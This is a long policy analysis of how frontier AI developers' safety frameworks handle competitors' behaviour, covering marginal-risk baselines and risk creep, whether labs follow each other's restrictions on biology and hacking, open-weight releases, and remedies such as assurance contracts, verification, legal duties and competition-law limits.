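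Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three situations in which rivals' behaviour affects what Anthropic will do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated AI research.

- *Anthropic in the lead.* Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
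- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay as needed until it does.
- *General upleveling.* There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

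These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that motivated the rewrite. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The commitment to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

The appendix also treats missing information differently than OpenAI's clause does. If OpenAI can't find out how well a rival protects its model, it can't confirm that its clause applies, so it keeps its safeguards in place. Anthropic, in the same position, lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to match its competitors. It admits that it will often lack this information and says it will use its best judgement.

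This became a practical question on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

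Neither of the commitments to delay clearly applies now. Anthropic may well soon have a highly capable model. But OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement the following week, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor is close. It would also struggle to show that every competitor is careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

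A version of the marginal-risk argument remains in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic can conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world and still go ahead, partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

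### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

OpenAI has probably been able to invoke its clause for hacking since June 2026, when GLM-5.2, which had few safeguards, caught up with the High-rated GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any reduction in safeguards under the clause. It tightened its default limits on hacking in November and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

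Anthropic likewise changed its policy instead of invoking the footnote. It wrote in February that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

Silence from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon is weaker evidence that they have not relied on comparisons with other models. They can apply these comparisons while testing a model, and the wording that Williams and colleagues quote does not require them to publish the result. If one of them had already decided that a model was harmless because GLM-5.3 could do the same things, outsiders might never find out.

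### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise. He grants that giving up the implied commitment to pause is the biggest change. He also stresses how much work the ASL-3 protections took, and says the highest level of security against theft isn't currently possible. A company that promised this security alone would have to break its promise or pause, and Karnofsky thinks "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

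Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it an incentive to decide that its models fell short of a high threshold, because passing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Test results were often ambiguous enough to allow that conclusion. Anthropic reports that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are already available.

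Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the threshold for automated research gives this argument some support, because the declaration would have been much harder to make if it had required a pause. Even without a required pause, though, Anthropic may have been slow to make it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

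Williams and Freund's main objection is that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and defended releasing the model, it would attract much less attention. Williams and Freund largely accept the reply that the footnote already let Anthropic avoid pausing. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave the promise in place and later argue that the added risk is small.

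That reply is good but incomplete. The old policy would have required Anthropic to claim an exception publicly, at a specific moment, and explain why a rival's conduct justified it. Anthropic can now continue without claiming one, so critics have less to hold it to.

Another objection is that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for rules that would solve it. Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further by setting out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, these include letting regulators block the release, or even the training, of models that pose unacceptable risks. However, thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

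Williams and Freund also wanted more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. Neither promise would have put Anthropic far behind a competitor. The company has since made one change in this direction by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

The harshest criticism thezvi relays comes from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. He counts version 3.0 among Anthropic's failures because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made anyway, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology very aggressively and standing up to the Department of War. Thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices, but still considers Anthropic's safety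 culture inadequate.

In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic has still held back alone under version 3.0, but this voluntary restraint doesn't resolve Calvin's complaint, which is about commitments. Anthropic chose this delay in a year of fast revenue growth. A commitment matters most when a company would prefer not to keep it, for instance if a rival had just taken a fifth of its customers.

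### When everyone measures against the riskiest model

*Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, 2025) names the two baselines for marginal risk. The pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, which new releases don't change. The post-AI baseline is the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a riskier one.

Suppose every developer uses the post-AI baseline and considers a 5% increase in risk too small to matter. If each new model is 5% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the risk after twelve releases is 1.05¹² ≈ 1.80 times the original level.

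| Releases so far | Increase over the riskiest existing model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | 5% | 48% |
| 12 | 5% | 80% |

Three developers that each release a model every three months make twelve releases a year. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the risk rises by about 80% in that year, even though each developer could truthfully report a 5% increase every time. The total depends on how large an increase counts as small. With steps of 2%, twelve releases raise the risk by 27%, and with steps of 10%, they more than triple it.

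Many releases will be no riskier than the riskiest existing model, so they won't change the baseline. The baseline falls only if the riskiest model is no longer available, which won't happen if its weights are public. A post-AI baseline therefore tends to rise without falling back.

OpenAI's conditions wouldn't necessarily prevent this. OpenAI has to judge that an adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and twelve 5% steps in a row might each pass that test. The conditions would work much better if OpenAI had to add up all the adjustments since a fixed date.

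### A slow rise and a sudden fall

Williams and colleagues compare the slow rise to water heating around a frog that doesn't notice. They also describe a faster route, in which one developer abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business.

Developers that relax their safeguards because a rival did can add more risk than the rival. Suppose six developers each have a model with a risk of 100, and one drops its filters, raising its model's risk to 180. Under a post-AI baseline, the other five may now go to 180 as well. If the risks from different models add up, the first developer raised the total from 600 to 680, and the other five raised it to 1,080, adding five times as much risk as the first. Under weakest-link risk, where the riskiest model sets the total, the total was already 180 after the first developer's move, and the others added nothing.

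A promise to stay more protective than the rival would barely slow this down, because each of the five could settle at 175 and the total would still be 1,055.

A sudden fall in safeguards is easy to see. If five companies weaken their filters in the same month, journalists, customers and governments can ask why, and a duty to announce the change gives them something to object to. A gradual fall may never include a decision big enough to make the news. Williams and colleagues think a gradual fall is especially likely if no regulator or other body tracks the total.

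### Why mistakes about rivals lead to looser safeguards

A developer that uses a competitor clause will sometimes misjudge its rival's model or safeguards. For instance, two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods, so a rival's model may be protected even if it lacks a particular filter.

A developer's mistakes in estimating its rival's risk don't cancel out, because the clauses that permit loosening work in only one direction. Suppose a developer and its one rival both have a risk of 100, and the developer is equally likely to estimate the rival's risk at 90 or 110. The developer loosens its safeguards to match if the estimate is 110, but changes nothing if it is 90. Its own risk therefore rises by 5 on average, even though its estimates are right on average.

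More rivals make this worse, because a developer can point to whichever one looks most dangerous. If it has five rivals and its errors about them are independent, the chance that at least one appears to be at 110 is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%. The developer would almost always have an excuse, even if all six companies were equally careful. Once it moves to 110, its rivals have a new model to compare themselves with.

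Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards counteracts this a little, because Anthropic has more work to do when a rival looks more careful. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation should also rule out the weakest excuses.

### Fixed baselines and limits on total risk

The simplest remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. With a tolerance of 5%, the second release in the example would then fail, because it is already 10% above the starting level. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for novel weapons, which compares a team using the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's newer model therefore can't keep an Anthropic model below that threshold, though it can still affect what Anthropic decides to do once the threshold is crossed.

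A fixed baseline becomes wasteful over time. A model that finds common flaws in source code looks dangerous against a 2023 baseline, so a developer might have to keep blocking that task long after anyone could download a model that does it well.

Another remedy is a cap on total risk. If the cap were 20% above the starting point, three of the 5% releases would fit under it (16%) but the fourth would not (22%). A cap addresses the slow rise directly, but somebody has to measure the total risk, and nobody can do so precisely. Somebody also has to divide the allowed increase among developers. In this example, the first three would use nearly all of it, and the fourth would have to hold back its model even though it added no more risk than theirs. Companies are unlikely to agree to that without a regulator.

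The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that comparing marginal risks can lead to "risk creep", and has suggested that companies harmonise their methods. Williams and colleagues note that it is still unclear what those methods should be. In the meantime, other developers could copy Anthropic's rule that its Risk Reports must acknowledge significant absolute risk, even when its own contribution is small. This would take little effort, and although it wouldn't stop total risk from rising, it would make a rise easier to notice.

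### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice answers only part of the question. It treats security (protecting a model's weights from theft) separately from safety measures such as filters. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let a signatory compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how much security it needs. This resembles Google DeepMind's exception, and the same reasoning supports both.

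It is less clear whether a company may make such comparisons when deciding on filters and other safety measures. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so the uncertainty probably doesn't come from misreading it. A signatory that weakened its biology filter in Europe because an open-weight model had none would take a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

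## Do rivals follow a developer that restricts first, and what would make them?

A restriction would have value beyond the attacks it blocks if it also led rivals to restrict. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have ended up with similar limits on biology and hacking, but each seems to have reacted mostly to what its own models could do. The clearest case of one developer matching another is a promise about outside evaluators, which drives away hardly any customers. Among open-weight developers, Z.ai adopted vetted access for two weeks, copying the closed companies, and Meta keeps its strongest model closed.

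### Biology safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and two months later OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but both companies were testing for the same danger, so their models may have reached the same level at about the same time.

The second explanation seems more likely. In February, OpenAI wrote in the safety report on its deep research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It revised its own framework in April, before Anthropic acted. Two months is also a short time to design, train and test a new set of filters, so OpenAI had probably begun the work before May.

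Anthropic's example could still have influenced OpenAI if the decision was close. Both companies restricted as a precaution, without proof that their models were dangerous, and it is easier to be cautious when the main rival has just done the same. OpenAI doesn't appear to have cited Anthropic's example as a reason.

Meta later used similar safeguards. When it introduced its closed model Muse Spark in April 2026, it credited the model's refusal of requests about biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Either explanation could also account for Meta's safeguards.

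### Hacking restrictions in 2026

Anthropic wasn't clearly the first developer to restrict access to hacking capabilities. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, using routing and vetted access. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April, and OpenAI blocked exploit writing for most users of GPT-6 Astra in September.

In May, OpenAI extended that arrangement by offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has fewer guardrails than the ordinary GPT-5.5, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos.

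Anthropic's stricter choice was to keep the whole of Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI did not copy it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with guardrails, although security tests suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. Two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters, routing to an older model, and a separate version for vetted users. This was closer to OpenAI's approach in February than to Anthropic's own in April. If either company copied the other, it may have been Anthropic. More probably, both wanted to sell to the public and to defenders at once, and there are few ways to do that.

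The US government also pushed for restrictions. In June, at its request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it didn't want such control to become usual. A company that restricts because officials asked isn't following its rival. In Astra's case, OpenAI's own framework called for stronger safeguards once the company had rated the model Critical.

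If a developer restricted a capability below its own threshold soon after a rival had done so, that would be better evidence that developers follow each other. No such case seems to be public.

### A promise that OpenAI matched

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Similar capabilities can't explain OpenAI's pledge, since no test result required either company to invite evaluators that week.

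Patience notes that by October, Anthropic had begun embedding the evaluators, giving them access to internal systems so they could report on its safety practices. A pledge to do the same is weaker evidence than actually embedding evaluators, and their usefulness will depend on how much each company lets them see and publish.

It was also an easy commitment to match, because an evaluator doesn't block customers' requests and so gives them no reason to leave. Amodei's essay more ambitiously proposed that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Altman's pledge did not commit OpenAI to anything specific on either proposal.

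Altman may have been responding to his own staff as much as to Anthropic. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

### What open-weight developers have done

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it followed earlier restrictions for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model, though the release is usually described as a plain refusal to follow. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so the company was probably surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them.

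Z.ai published the weights anyway on 28 August. The delay gave defenders a small head start, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting access controls at OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman had warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

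Z.ai attached a safety condition to the GLM-5.3 licence. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. The condition affects a few very large companies, which are the least likely to use the model for crime.

Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, is a more complicated case. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers. Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from an American company. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because others can modify it, and that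 the model passed release criteria from its safety framework.

In April, when Muse Spark was closed, Meta judged its catastrophic risks acceptable for release in the Meta AI app. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) attributes this partly to "deployment safeguards", which don't come with downloaded weights. The open version therefore has to rely on safeguards built into the model. The extra training may partly compensate, but users can remove trained refusals.

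Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This is a change for Meta, which used to promote open models vocally. But Meta also wants to sell Muse Wonder, and outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety.

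No open-weight developer appears to have finished a model, found it dangerous and permanently withheld the weights for that reason alone. Muse Wonder is the closest case. DeepSeek's December policy could lead to such a decision but has not yet done so.

There is better evidence of developers removing dangerous knowledge, at least in biology. Meta filtered such knowledge out of the training data for the closed Muse Spark, and Muse Spark Open may share that data. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted malicious retraining much better and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model dangerous documents to work from. Filtering is probably also less suited to preventing hacking, because much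 of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it.

Z.ai co-wrote that framework, which came out after GLM-5.3. It recommends stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, staged release for models of moderate risk, and no release for models that cross a red line. These recommendations are closer to the closed companies' position than anything Z.ai did in August, but they are advice to developers in general, not a promise about Z.ai's next model.

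### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Most of the industry opposes government restrictions on open weights. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, who considered measures against Chinese developers. Technology companies published a letter in response on 24 July. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counts 77 signatories in the first few days. OpenAI signed within hours and Google soon after, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft's August copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists well over 200 signatories, including Meta and Amazon.

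The signatories gave four main reasons. Open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying the highest prices. They create competition among developers and among the companies that host models. They let customers keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also let many people look for flaws, whereas a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

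The signatories also conceded that a developer loses control of a model after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This request is difficult to reconcile with the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google, which call for safeguards when tests show a dangerous capability, before anyone has been hurt. The two companies can still sign consistently if they think developers should act before harm occurs and governments only afterward. But then every earlier restriction is voluntary, which is how the collective action problem arises.

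Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He said the company had never wanted a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, but doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

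He also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against large-scale distillation.

Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and its critics say its warnings are meant to hold back cheaper competitors before its share listing. Nvidia and Microsoft, which signed the letter, earn money from the chips and cloud services that run other people's models. Amodei has the stronger factual case about biology. The signatories have a good point about defenders, since Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 that same month. Neither point resolves what to do about a model that is useful for defence and dangerous in other ways.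 Testing before release would at least identify such models.

### Pledges that bind once others join

If setting an example rarely moves rivals, developers could change the incentives. One way is an assurance contract, in which each party promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites use this arrangement when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

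In the two-developer example, suppose each company can sign a contract to restrict that takes effect only if both sign, and that neither restricts otherwise. Each company then gets −1.2 if both sign and −2 if either refuses. Signing can't make a company worse off, because it never has to restrict alone, so it no longer needs to be 60% sure that its rival will restrict too.

If customers switch, companies still have an incentive to break the contract. A company that secretly does so gets 0 instead of −1.2, so the penalty has to exceed 1.2. If customers stay, a company gains nothing by breaking the contract, so the contract needs little enforcement.

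The hard part is deciding how many signatures the contract should require. If all twelve companies with safety frameworks must sign and each is independently 90% likely to, the contract takes effect only 28% of the time. If ten are enough, the chance rises to 89%, but up to two companies may then stay out and attract customers and attackers.

Countries drafting treaties have also had to choose how many must join before the rules take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never entered into force because some of them haven't ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in 1989. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Similar restrictions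 would be difficult to apply to model weights that anyone can download.

AI developers don't appear to have signed an assurance contract. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them are careful comes closest, but it doesn't require rivals to respond and sets no date for action. Such a contract would bind a foreign open-weight developer only if that developer signed it. Z.ai or DeepSeek might sign one covering biology, because filtering the training data would still let them publish most of a model's abilities. They would give up far more by signing one covering hacking.

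### Checking one another

A developer often can't tell whether its rival is keeping its word, and verification addresses this obstacle. For cooperation to be worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer had to value the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. Slower detection raises that minimum to 77%, or to 84% if the rival takes three rounds to notice. Faster detection therefore makes cooperation worthwhile for less patient developers.

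A developer can check some of a rival's safeguards without the rival's permission. OpenAI, for example, can buy an account with Anthropic, send a thousand borderline requests and count the refusals. It can't see whom Anthropic has admitted to vetted access, what those customers do, or how Anthropic's own staff use an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators could see these things, but for their work to count as mutual verification, both companies would need evaluators who ask the same questions and publish comparable answers.

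Outsiders can easily test an open-weight model once it is released, but by then anyone can download it. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 without access to Z.ai's systems and finished on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release on 16 June. To check a promise to withhold a dangerous model, an evaluator needs access inside the company before release. Z.ai's two weeks with security partners show that a Chinese developer will let some outsiders test a model early, though Z.ai chose the partners and decided when to publish.

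Verification makes other mechanisms work better by showing which developers have earned cooperation or a penalty. It doesn't give developers a reason to restrict if they never wanted to.

### A legal duty on every seller

A law can remove the commercial advantage of not restricting. If every seller in a market must have the same safeguard, customers who dislike it cannot legally buy from a seller without it. In the two-developer example, a fine above 3.2 was enough to remove the advantage.

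The law has to cover rivals equally, because a restriction on only one company is still unilateral when the government imposes it. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the US export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026 didn't stop OpenAI from updating GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios found it unclear why OpenAI could go ahead.

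The EU has come closest to a common duty. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, as TechCentral.ie explains. If a model does pose such a risk, the European Commission can demand an assessment before release and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the Act still applies to Meta. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't require them all to use the same filter, so two companies could comply with rather different restrictions.

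A fine based on revenue also deters some companies more than others. A 3% fine is $6 billion for a company with $200 billion in annual revenue, but $30 million for one with $1 billion. A young open-weight developer might accept the smaller fine to become famous.

European or American law can reach a Chinese developer that wants customers in those markets. It can also reach the platforms that host model weights and the large companies that run them, which Tse and colleagues see as the main remaining places to control access. But the law can't delete copies that people have already downloaded or stop a criminal from getting the weights elsewhere. To prevent misuse, the legal duty has to apply before the weights are published and in the country where the developer works.

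That means China would have to adopt a similar rule. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if Mythos-level models are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would serve China's interests too. A Chinese national standards committee has already asked developers and open-source communities to agree on rules and prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues. But GLM-5.3 came out in China more than four months after Mythos Preview, and no Chinese rule stopped its developer from releasing the weights publicly.

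### What competition law allows

Rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a society of engineers had violated the Act by banning competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court said that anyone who thinks competition is dangerous should take the argument to Congress. This is awkward for AI developers, because the argument for a joint restriction is largely that competition makes each of them less careful.

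European law is a little more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine manufacturers to set a minimum efficiency standard by agreeing to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, which in effect set a maximum standard.

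An agreement that every developer will meet a minimum standard for biology filters looks more like the first case. It would still be harder to defend, because EU law requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and a filter against weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier still, since it directly limits what customers can buy. Shared test methods are probably safest, as long as the companies don't discuss prices, customers or release dates.

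Developers can avoid much of the competition-law problem by not making an agreement. Each may announce a restriction and hope that others copy it, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's evaluators. In the US, rivals may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, as the signatories of the July letter lobbied against restrictions. A contract that takes effect when rivals sign is an agreement, so companies would want approval from competition authorities, or a specific legal exemption, before relying on one.

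### Matching the device to the game

| Version of the game | Assurance contract | Verification | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay, all developers willing | Enough by itself | Makes signing easier | Works, but may be more than is needed |
| Customers switch | Works only with a penalty for cheating | Needed to detect cheating | Best fit, if it covers every seller |
| A developer publishes equally capable weights, weakest-link risk | Never takes effect, or protects nobody | Reveals the problem but doesn't solve it | Works only if it applies before release and where the developer is based |

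Most customers seem to stay when a developer restricts a capability, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably closer to the first row than the second. They already restrict similar capabilities, so a contract would mainly stop them from loosening their safeguards one after another. Embedded evaluators would make the contract credible. The main obstacle might be competition law.

For hacking, the third row is the more serious problem, and nobody has yet put a suitable device in place. A law that covered Z.ai's next model would leave GLM-5.3 in circulation, so it could only stop freely available hacking ability from rising further. To do that, it would have to be in force in China before a developer there matched GPT-6 Astra, which could happen in early 2027 at the recent pace.
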